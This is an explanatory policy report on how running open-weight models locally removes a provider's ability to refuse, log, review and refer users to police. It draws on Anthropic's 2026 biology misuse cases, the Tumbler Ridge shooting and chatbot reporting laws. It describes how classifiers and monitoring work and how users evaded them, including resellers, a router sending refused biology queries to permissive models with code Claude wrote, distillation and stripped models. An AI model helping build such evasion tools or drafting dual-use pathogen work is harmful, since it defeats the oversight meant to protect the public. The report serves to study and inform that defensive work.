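# Locally run open-weight AI models and the loss of provider visibility into attackers

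## What an AI provider can see, and what running a model offline removes

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, run and change. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds. Well-known open-weight models include Llama, DeepSeek and Kimi. A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is available only through a service that its developer controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the older phrase "open source" for downloadable models because developers often publish the weights but keep back the training data and much of the code.

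When someone types a question into a commercial AI service, the company that runs it (the provider) receives the question and can decline to answer, keep a copy, close the account or call the police. A provider can do none of this when someone runs a downloaded model on hardware they control (local use), because the question isn't sent to anyone. For almost everyone, this difference is a matter of convenience or privacy. The security concern is the very rare user who is working alone towards a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attack.

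### One request through a commercial service

Suppose a man with no training in biology opens an account with a large AI company to get help growing a dangerous microbe. Before he types anything, the provider knows the contact details on his account and, if he pays, his card or bank. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also asks some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside firm, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can consult them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal.

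His question then reaches the model, which will most likely refuse to answer, because developers train models to decline requests of this kind. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for a model released in September 2026, gives the model 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses to the company's most severe biological test prompts, and 0.970 for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either research or harm. In a separate test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, the safeguarded model refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and let through 95.3 per cent of the harmless ones. The two sets of prompts differ, so these results do not contradict OpenAI's scores. By SecureBio's standard, about one in six of the requests that the model should have refused got through, though the answers were not necessarily dangerous.

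Users notice when a model refuses a request, but OpenAI also runs classifiers around the model, which are programs that sort text into categories. A fast classifier scans every conversation for sensitive topics and passes whatever it flags to a slower model, which judges what kind of threat the answer could serve and blocks the most dangerous answers. Blocked answers include those that would only make risky laboratory work easier, such as help troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. Vetted life-science organisations can apply for looser settings.

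The provider usually keeps a record of a request, whether or not the model answers it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company erases deleted chats from ordinary Claude accounts within 30 days. If its automated systems flagged a chat as breaking its rules, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Some business customers used to have agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing, but since June 2026 they have had to accept 30 days of storage to use its strongest models. The reason Anthropic gives in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is that some attacks become visible only across many requests.

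In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI, by contrast, promises not to keep prompts or answers from eligible business customers. It is testing a system that automatically looks for patterns across their requests and shows OpenAI's staff only the type and severity of an alert. So the provider of a closed model may not have a log that its staff can read. When a business builds its own product on a model, the provider may also be able to identify the business but not the person using the product. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that these businesses attach a stable identifier for each end user, which lets it block one individual for suspicious biological or chemical activity.

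People review what the classifiers flag. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff read a flagged conversation in context, decide whether the user has broken the rules, and ban the user if so. They send a small share of cases for deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A case can meet that test even if the user has not named a target, a method and a date. Bans are far more common than deeper investigations or police reports. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts for breaches of every kind in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*.

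Police who suspect someone for other reasons can also ask for the provider's logs, even if nobody at the company noticed anything. OpenAI hands over user data in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025). Governments made 146 requests for the content of conversations, 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Those figures cover all types of crime, and requests for content are few for a service of ChatGPT's size.

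OpenAI does not expect every layer of its safeguards to work every time. It worries less about a single answer that slips through because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated help with his particular problems over several stages of the work. Each time he comes back, the provider has another chance to block him or notice a pattern. Local use defeats this part of the design most completely, because however often the user returns for help, his requests leave no pattern outside his own machine.

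### Four ways to reach a model

Whether a company can see how someone uses an open-weight model depends on where the model runs. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three places: hardware the user owns, a general-purpose server rented from a cloud company, and the service of a host, a company that offers other developers' models ready to use. The original developer does not see the prompts by default in any of these cases, but a host may well see them.

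Hosts carry a great deal of the traffic. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models at many different companies, serves more than 5 million developers and connects to over 60 providers, according to a16z's *The State of AI*. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026), by the market-research firm Sacra, puts its volume at about 250 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a month. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, calculates that open-weight models accounted for 69.1 per cent of the OpenRouter tokens that could be matched to a named model in the latest week he examined. People who use a routing service like to shop around among models, so that share is a poor guide to the market as a whole. It does show that a very large number of people use open-weight models through companies that could inspect the traffic if they chose. No comparable count exists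 for local use, because it doesn't pass through a provider that could measure it.

The table compares the routes. Its entries describe the usual arrangement, and individual companies depart from it.

| Point of control | Developer's own service | Third-party host | Rented server | User's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | Yes; ID checks for some users | Yes, with the host or a routing service | Yes, with the cloud company | None |
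| Refusal | Yes; the user cannot retrain it away at will | Depends on the version the host offers | Only if the user leaves it in place | Only if the user leaves it in place |
| Automated classifiers | Yes | At the host's choice | None by default | None |
| Stored log | Usually; some business customers are exempt | Varies widely between hosts | Only what the user saves | Only what the user saves |
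| Human review | Of flagged conversations | Possible where the host keeps a log | Not of prompts, as a rule | None |
| Ban | Yes | Yes, from that host | The company can close the account, but the user may hold other copies of the model | Impossible; nobody can recall a downloaded copy |
| Referral to police | Possible | Possible if the host looks | Unlikely on the strength of prompts | Only by someone who learns of the plan another way |
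| Who holds a record | The developer, or a cloud company that serves the model for it | The host, sometimes a routing service too | The cloud company, for identity, billing and machine use | The user alone |

The host column is the least settled. OpenRouter does not store prompts or answers by default, except for suspected child sexual abuse material, and the hosts behind it set their own policies, ranging from no routine storage to storage for safety purposes. Hosted use is therefore not necessarily monitored. But a host knows which models it is serving, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with hosts on some forms of monitoring. A government could also press hosts to do this. When a model runs on a private machine, developers and governments have no host to approach.

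Even a user in the last column leaves traces. The model and any saved conversations sit on a disk, and investigators who seize the disk may be able to read them. But they must already have a reason to seize the machine, so these traces give no early warning.

### Why people run models locally

Nearly all the reasons for running a model offline are ordinary. A hospital or a bank may have a legal duty to keep its records away from outside companies, and Kapoor and colleagues point to health care and finance as the fields where local use matters most. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report on open weights by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, makes a similar point about computer security. A firm can analyse sensitive data without sending it to a third party, and can cut its costs by trimming a model to fit a single task. Researchers also benefit because a downloaded copy stays the same,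 whereas companies regularly retire closed models, making experiments that depended on them impossible to repeat. Some research also needs a model without safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that simulated human behaviour online, including toxic speech that most commercial services would have suppressed.

Running a model locally is almost useless as a warning sign, because attack plotters are so rare and lawful private users so numerous. Any scheme that treated it as suspicious would overwhelm investigators with leads about hospitals, hobbyists and graduate students.

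### The argument under test

*The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers from The Counterfactual, warns that if someone uses an open-weight model to plan a biological attack, there is typically no way to know, because the model is running locally. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A lone plotter lacks the expertise that an attack requires.
2. If he seeks it from other people, or from a service that a company runs, he exposes himself.
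3. A capable model on his own machine supplies the expertise without exposing him.
4. So refusal and reporting no longer stand in his way.

Anyone who accepts the argument's premises will find its conclusion hard to reject. The premises may be wrong, though, and each can be tested against evidence.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. A model that answers questions helps with the first two. It does not provide a laboratory or a year free of other obligations, so good advice changes little for an attacker who lacks those. Knowing the steps of a procedure is also a different kind of expertise from being able to carry them out. A trial in which 153 novices attempted practical biology,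 some with AI help, bears directly on that difference.

The second premise assumes that providers are vigilant, which they may or may not be. To expose a plotter, a company has to notice him and then tell somebody. Anthropic's biology cases of 2026 are evidence about the first step, and the Tumbler Ridge case, in which OpenAI flagged a user and did not inform the police, is evidence about the second. The weaker provider monitoring is, the less a plotter gains by escaping it, which is awkward for people on both sides.

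Premise 3 holds only if the private model knows enough, answers instead of refusing, and runs on equipment that one person can obtain, which is a real obstacle for the largest models. The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark addresses refusal because it covers stripped models, which are open-weight models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse. OpenAI's tests on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, address how much dangerous capability a determined expert could draw out of such a model. The Chinese model Kimi K3 illustrates the tradeoff between capability and size.

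Even when no AI provider can see someone using a model offline, other people may notice them if they talk to friends, buy equipment or order materials. The Anderegg prosecution, which concerned a different kind of offence involving an offline model, is evidence of how such a user is discovered. The screening of synthetic DNA orders is a test of whether checking purchases of materials can replace provider logs as a way to detect attackers.

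### More dangerous than what?

All of this requires a comparison, and the standard one is marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues define it as the additional risk that open models bring to society relative to existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. Their framework asks an analyst to do six things:

1. name the threat and the attacker;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
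3. describe the defences that exist without them;
4. produce evidence of the added risk;
5. ask how easily new defences could meet it;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Six of seven published studies of misuse were incomplete when measured against this list, including the one on biosecurity. Those six could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the danger, though this did not make them wrong.

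How much an open-weight model helps an attacker depends largely on what it is compared with, and Zhang notes that analysts often struggle to agree on the comparison. Compared with a web search, it may add patient tutoring. Compared with a closed model, it may add no knowledge and only remove the refusals, and even that advantage shrinks if the closed model's safeguards are easy to defeat. Compared with the open-weight models that people downloaded last year, which cannot be recalled, a new release adds only its improvement in ability.

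Reference points also go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues could cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. NTIA wrote the same year that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift (additional help) over open sources on the internet. That conclusion can't be assumed to hold in 2026. On OpenAI's test of troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures, GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4 per cent, compared with 36.4 for a human expert at the 80th percentile. The score alone doesn't show that Astra could help someone make a weapon, and Astra is a closed model behind all the safeguards described above. But any estimate of what an open-weight model adds now has to allow for models that can outscore specialists at diagnosing a failed experiment.

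NTIA's other point has held up better. Physically producing a pathogen, toxin or chemical agent still takes equipment and skill, so information may not be the highest barrier.

Measuring only uplift would also miss part of what local use changes. If a locally run model knows exactly as much as a closed one, and both give a plotter the same answer to a question, the plotter gains nothing extra from the local model, so it is harmless by that measure. But using it removes the third defence on Kapoor and colleagues' list, because there is no log for a reviewer to read or a court to demand. How much that loss matters depends on how often someone would have used the log to stop an attacker.

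## Anthropic's 2026 biology cases: what account monitoring found

The fullest public evidence of a provider using its records in this way is Anthropic's report on misuse of its Claude models, published on 10 September 2026. The biology chapter describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also have helped develop a weapon. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published such evidence about its own platform before. Anthropic left out the scientists' names, institutions and countries. It does not claim that any of them meant harm, and identifying them could endanger them.

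The people in these cases were working scientists who had got around Anthropic's ban on using Claude from certain countries, and none was a lone attacker. The cases are therefore good evidence of what a company can work out from its records, but much weaker evidence of whether it would catch an amateur planning an attack at home.

### Five research projects and a sweep

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The application looked like civilian science, but the work was due to take place at a military research institute. This worried Anthropic enough to investigate, even though the classifier had already blocked every exchange connected with the request. The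 investigators linked the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not operate access to AI models. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and told the government and the other AI companies affected, but the platform's operator returned within days.

That same month Anthropic found a researcher using Claude to plan and analyse experiments on how a highly lethal bird flu adapts to mammals. The work took place at a credible institution, but the account concealed the researcher's identity and location. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all with models from Anthropic's weakest class, because the classifiers on the stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. The project was more worrying, since the data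 suggested that the research group had samples of the virus.

Another user wanted a grant application for work on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, at a state-linked laboratory. Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifier did not block it because the application focused on weakening the virus. The account itself looked suspicious because more than a dozen unrelated customers were sharing it through a reseller, they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and its logins led back to a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

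The remaining two cases concerned toxins, which cannot spread from person to person as a virus can. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing improved versions, saying the aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants. Some of the molecules could lead to paralysing agents as well as medicines. Anthropic learned from material the researcher had shared with Claude that the work belonged to a state-supported programme. The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national programme and wrote its quarterly progress reports with Claude, telling it to be vague about the identities of some of the agents. The classifier let most of this work through. Anthropic closed the accounts in May 2026, citing its rule about location in both cases.

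Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, blurred this distinction by describing all of them as potentially concerning. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, an assessment for the newsletter *Underlying Conditions*, points out that the company did not say how many of the 35 had notable dual-use potential. Without that number, nobody can calculate how often this kind of monitoring finds something dangerous. A search that starts from institutions will also miss people who don't belong to one.

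### What the records added to a refusal

From the request that its classifier blocked in the chikungunya case, Anthropic could tell only that somebody wanted help with a troubling grant application. Its records linked the request to a platform, and the platform to many other virologists at civilian and military institutions. The records also included remarks by the platform's developer, who described academic researchers as customers frustrated by Claude's refusals. Investigators later found research outputs that Claude had helped to edit, and inferred from them that the project had gone beyond a proposal.

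Some of the most important facts came from routine paperwork. A progress report to a funder reveals who is paying for the research, which a question about a venom molecule does not. The instruction to keep the agents' identities vague would mean little alone, since scientists have commercial and professional reasons for discretion. It means more in a quarterly report to a national programme, from a user who has also hidden their location.

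The users' motives are open to dispute. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that attempts to get around access controls could reflect a wish for secrecy, which can indicate a weapons programme. They could equally come from scientists who want the best tools for their careers and live in a country where Anthropic won't sell to them. An AI and biosecurity expert who spoke to Gounder anonymously also found the cases compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the help that American and European colleagues already get. A regional ban gives every scientist it covers a reason to hide, so hiding is weak evidence of dangerous intent.

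Anthropic could also use the logs to estimate how much its model had helped the bird-flu researcher. Laboratory tests can't show this, because they measure only what a model could do for somebody. Probably no one could make such an estimate for a model run on a private machine unless investigators later seized the disk.

### Why a classifier for novices let the toxin work through

Anthropic built its biology classifier to keep novices from getting information that would help them make known, potentially catastrophic biological weapons. The toxin researchers were experts working on new compounds, so most of their requests fell outside its scope. Anthropic says the classifier was working as intended.

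Anthropic tried the obvious remedy of blocking more when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the classifier flags a question, the system passes it to a less capable model, Opus 5. The developers deliberately included a safety margin of questions that were very likely harmless, so people asking about symptoms or laboratory results could not get answers from Fable 5 either. In August the company narrowed the block, which cut the number of biology questions passed to Opus 5 by about 85 per cent in its own testing. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology or drug development.

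This block probably would have kept the toxin researchers away from Fable 5. But it would also keep out people doing work like the research behind captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The block also has a limited effect on a determined user, because Opus 5 takes over when Fable 5's classifier fires, and Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus application in an hour.

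The user's purpose may not appear anywhere in the text, and a better classifier would not solve that problem. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science, because nobody had told them what the programme was for. If one of them had used a chatbot, he could have described his work honestly and still misled anyone reading the conversation.

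Amateurs are less likely to benefit from this ambiguity. They would tend to ask about known agents and need elementary help, which is the pattern the classifier targets, and they may not know how to make their questions look like ordinary research. Anthropic treats openly stated malice as a sign of limited sophistication. The toxin cases therefore show a serious gap in the defence against skilled researchers, but they don't suggest that the same classifier would fail against a novice.

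### The case for stored records and verified users

Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone can't safeguard frontier biology. It also wants to check who its users are and where they work, and to keep enough of their text to notice misuse. The chikungunya case is its best argument for keeping text, because some of the platform's users reached Claude through services that stored no prompts or answers, and kept doing so after the bans.

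The company's rules are narrower than its argument. The 30-day minimum applies only to the models listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which are all versions of Fable and Mythos. The models Anthropic names in the biology cases (Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5) are not on the list, so eligible business customers can still use them under agreements that leave no stored text. Anthropic also temporarily lets some businesses use the Fable models without retention for internal applications. This exception is meant to last until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready, a scheme that lets a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the scheme does not include human review by Anthropic's employees.

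These concessions probably do little to weaken defenses against lone attackers. Few people plan a solitary attack through a bank's corporate account, and the real-time classifiers run with or without them. The concessions matter more for investigations like the chikungunya one, where investigators had to piece together evidence from many accounts.

Verified access means giving the most capable biology tools only to people whose credentials the company has checked. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model available to vetted organisations and a Life Sciences Verification Program through which researchers can apply for more advanced capabilities. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* describes similar requirements. Applicants must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for their organisation, and a research purpose that fits its mission.

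A lone amateur would struggle to meet those conditions. Several of the scientists in Anthropic's cases might have met all of them if they had lived in another country, because they had real laboratories and funders, and their projects suited their employers. When an institution's mission is itself the danger, checking that a project fits the mission gives no protection, and the company has to exclude whole countries instead. Verified access is therefore better suited to stopping amateurs than to stopping the state-backed researchers whose cases Anthropic uses to argue for it. But an amateur whom a company turns away can still download an open-weight model.

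### Where the blocked users went

Both users who ran into the classifiers continued with other models. The bird-flu researcher used weaker Claude models, switching to another when Anthropic retired the first. The developer of the chikungunya platform built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. After the bans in May, the developer extended it to send biology questions to more permissive models by default. Claude wrote much of the code. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not name the competing model or say whether it answered.

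Monitoring and blocking displaced some of this work to other models, but they are still useful because a scientist who has to settle for a worse model gets worse help. Anthropic estimates that the bird-flu researcher got much less help from the weak models than a stronger one would have given. This benefit shrinks as the permissive alternatives improve. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of improving their models by training them on Claude's answers, a practice known as distillation, which passes on the ability without the safeguards.

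Switching to another company's model may not hide a user from providers. Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with the other AI companies involved, which could then check their own records. While investigating distillation, Anthropic also found that some people who thought they were using another model were using Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over one ten-day period. One request came from a user who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military and was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Moonshot declined to comment to CNN, McPhillips reports.

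Anthropic doesn't describe anyone who moved from Claude to a model on their own machine, but this is very weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The company learned about the competing models because the platform's developer kept using Claude to build the software that accessed them. If someone closed their account and downloaded a model, Anthropic would see only a final login, as it would with any customer who had lost interest.

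### Were these weapons developers?

Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, read the report before its release. He told the New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also saw the report early and took it as real-world support for the fear that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

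Both go further than Anthropic. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon, though he found gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning. Koblentz thinks it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. He told Gounder that the pathogens are current threats to public health and that the US military also pays for research on infectious diseases that endanger its troops. To judge whether a project belongs to a weapons programme, he would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and independent evidence that the country has such a programme. Anthropic's logs provided some of this information for some of the users. Koblentz has the stronger argument on the evidence published so far.

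Anthropic was also describing its own safeguards while preparing to sell shares to the public. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, an Associated Press story, mentions the planned share sale and quotes the company's statement that these were its "most notable and novel" cases, not typical ones. Because Anthropic chose which cases to publish, the five cases can't establish how reliable its monitoring is, and they would not include a classifier failure that nobody noticed. The passages that embarrass Anthropic deserve more trust: the operator who returned within days, the toxin work that went through, and the code that Claude wrote for a rival's benefit.

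No outsider can check the rest, and no law required Anthropic to look for these users or publish what it found. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the company for doing both but considers it bad news that the work was voluntary. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports his view that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objects to private companies making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight, WDBO reports. The toxin cases illustrate his concern because Anthropic alone had to decide how suspicious to be of a painkiller project.

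The experts most worried about AI and biological weapons tend to focus on less skilled users. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security specialists in which 70 per cent thought AI already makes the development of a bioweapon meaningfully more likely, or will within two to three years. They saw the main threat as a lower barrier for less skilled people and states. Nobody in Anthropic's five cases fits the description of a less skilled person. There may be few such people on Claude, Anthropic may have stopped some without writing about them, or it may have missed them. The published cases don't show which explanation is right.

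Many of the signs that helped Anthropic would be missing for such a person. An American amateur working at home has no regional ban to get round, no military institute in his grant application and no reseller whose other customers draw attention to him. Anthropic would have to recognise him from what he asked. It would then have to decide whether to tell the police, which is harder when the user is a private individual with no accomplices and, perhaps, no stated target.

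## Tumbler Ridge: a user was flagged and the police were not told

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT the previous June without telling the police. The case shows what can happen once staff have noticed an alarming private individual and must decide whether to call the police, but because the attack was a shooting, it can't show whether a provider would recognise a chemical or biological plot.

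### The ban and what followed

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who closed it for breaking the rules. But they did not find "credible and imminent planning", then the company's threshold for referring a case to the police.

The messages described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* reports that some employees took them as a sign of possible real violence and urged the company to alert the police. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, add that the system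 had flagged the conversations more than once and that the company's leadership made the final decision. Not telling the police was therefore a decision that people inside OpenAI disputed, rather than an oversight.

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary admits the company found a second account only after the attacker's name became public. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, November 2026) describes a media report alleging that violent conversations took place in the months before the attack. If so, some may have happened after the ban, on an account OpenAI had not connected with the first.

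The company contacted the police only after the shooting. On 11 February its representatives met a British Columbia official to discuss opening an office in Canada but did not mention the account, according to the provincial government's statement in Q107. The next day they asked the province how to reach the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Even if the reviewers had referred the case in June, they might first have had to find out whom to call. In O'Leary's letter, the company promises direct points of contact with Canadian police.

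### Where the chain broke

A provider's records can help the police stop an attack only if four things happen. The system has to flag the user, reviewers have to recognise the danger, the company has to make a referral, and the police have to act in time. These requirements compound. If each step worked 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only 41 per cent of the time. (The 80 per cent is invented.)

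The Tumbler Ridge user was flagged eight months before the attack, which was ample warning. The review also partly worked, since reviewers saw the right conversations and were alarmed by them. But the police were not told and had no chance to act, so nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the shooting.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the attack. That is plausible but unproven. The police would have received descriptions of violence that OpenAI did not consider a plan, and they might have had no grounds for an arrest. They could still have visited and asked about things OpenAI couldn't check. Giansante notes that the authorities are investigating the attacker's access to weapons at home and the mental health support available. A referral in June could have prompted those enquiries much earlier.

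OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. O'Leary writes that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer an account, and that the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today. She says OpenAI was working with outside experts on the criteria "several months" before her letter, so that work probably began before the attack. The new criteria only help with an old case if someone reopens it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later promised Eby that the company would review previously flagged accounts and report directly to the RCMP, according to The Tyee (2026).

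O'Leary does not say how many other accounts are reported to the police under the new criteria. That number would be a better test of the criteria than a promise to report this account, which is easy to make once you know that its owner killed eight people.

Altman apologised to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", and the family of a badly injured girl sued for negligence (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). Witnesses to the shooting brought 30 more lawsuits in early September. Eby blamed OpenAI for withdrawing from mediation and said the province intended to join the litigation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

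British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating. At the end of October, the office was still seeking documents, and OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the office's order to produce them (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)). For now, the public explanation of the June decision comes from OpenAI's account and anonymous sources in the press.

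### A hundred attackers among a billion users

A provider might hesitate to report everyone it flags because most of them could be harmless. Suppose a hypothetical service has one billion users, 100 of whom are planning attacks. If it flags 90 per cent of the attackers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 90 attackers and about one million harmless people, so only about one flagged user in 11,000 is an attacker. Cutting the false alarms tenfold would still leave about 1,100 harmless people for each attacker.

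Human review can improve these odds a great deal. A large company could afford the labour, since a million cases at ten minutes each would occupy about 90 full-time reviewers for a year. Accuracy is the harder problem. If the reviewers correctly dismissed 99 per cent of the false flags and kept 90 per cent of the true ones, they would refer 81 attackers and about 10,000 harmless people. For half of the referrals to be correct, they would have to dismiss more than 99.99 per cent of the false flags.

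Still, one correct referral in about 125 may be worth having. Canada's share of those 10,000 mistaken referrals, by population, would be about 50, which its police could probably handle. Whether 50 harmless people should have to explain their private conversations to an officer depends partly on how the police treat them. An officer who knows that most such reports are mistaken can knock on the door and talk, which would be much better than an armed raid.

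Context makes reviewers more accurate. A flagged sentence about a shooting could come from a novelist, a frightened relative or someone rehearsing an attack, and the rest of the conversation often shows which. Reviewers can also see whether the user keeps returning to the subject. They can't see the user's medical history, or whether the user has guns at home or has threatened a classmate, and they will miss a user who never mentions the plan in the chat. The police can get some of that information, which is a reason to refer some cases to them before the company is certain.

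Sharon Bauer, a privacy lawyer quoted by Q107, thinks a reporting threshold below "imminent" would stigmatise people and produce false alarms, while one set too high would miss genuine threats. Nobody outside the companies can say which threshold would best balance these risks, because the real error rates are unknown. Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina told Q107 he wants data on the people whom AI and social media companies have removed for threatening harm, including whether anyone followed up on them offline. Without follow-up, a company can't learn whether the users it decided not to report were harmless.

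For biological and chemical plots, the number of false alarms per real attacker could be higher or lower than for shootings. Far fewer people ask for detailed help with a pathogen than write about guns, so a good classifier might raise fewer false alarms. But such attackers are also much rarer, and many of the people asking are scientists.

### What companies would have to report

Canadian privacy law allows but does not require a company to disclose personal information when it believes there is a risk of significant harm (see Q107), so the company sets its own threshold for disclosure. Giansante contrasts this with banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and with health professionals, who have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat. She argues that Parliament should create a similar duty for AI companies.

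The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. The bill would cover chatbots as well as social media. On 5 December it was still in committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

The bill as introduced does not require chatbot companies to report dangerous users to the police. Under the main provisions, quoted in Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34*, if a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone, the service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a human being. A user who wrote violent scenarios without expressing such an intention might not trigger this rule. The government could prescribe further measures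 by regulation, which could include a duty to notify the police.

Each company would also have to give a new regulator a safety plan with its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police. A company could apparently comply by stating that it has none. The rule would have required OpenAI to disclose its June 2025 threshold, but OpenAI could have kept that threshold and made the same decision.

No US measure described here would clearly have required a report either. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires chatbot operators to adopt protocols for suicide and self-harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Another California bill, the PAUSE Act, proposed extending such protocols to statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm other people, but only for companion chatbots (California State Assembly).

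A separate California law requires large AI companies to tell the state about potentially catastrophic uses of their systems. The threshold is at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 injuries or deaths (Q107). Tumbler Ridge fell below that, but a successful biological attack could easily exceed it. The law therefore comes closest to covering the attacks at issue here, although reporting a catastrophic risk to a state agency differs from calling the local police about a named user.

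Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and its attorney general has proposed a law that would make companies liable when their chatbots are involved in crimes (State AG Report). Such liability would give companies a strong reason to report doubtful cases, even if the law didn't require them to. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the requirements in state and federal chatbot bills into six groups, from transparency to liability, and reporting users to the police is not one of them.

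### The privacy objections

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, sees little difference between making AI companies report their users and making Google monitor and report on email. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he said that, leaving hindsight aside, OpenAI's high threshold was "quite reasonable", and he asked for more transparency about how companies apply such rules. Bill C-34's safety plans would partly provide this. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, objected on practical grounds that chatbots receive a vast amount of material that could suggest some kind of harm, and that the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of it.

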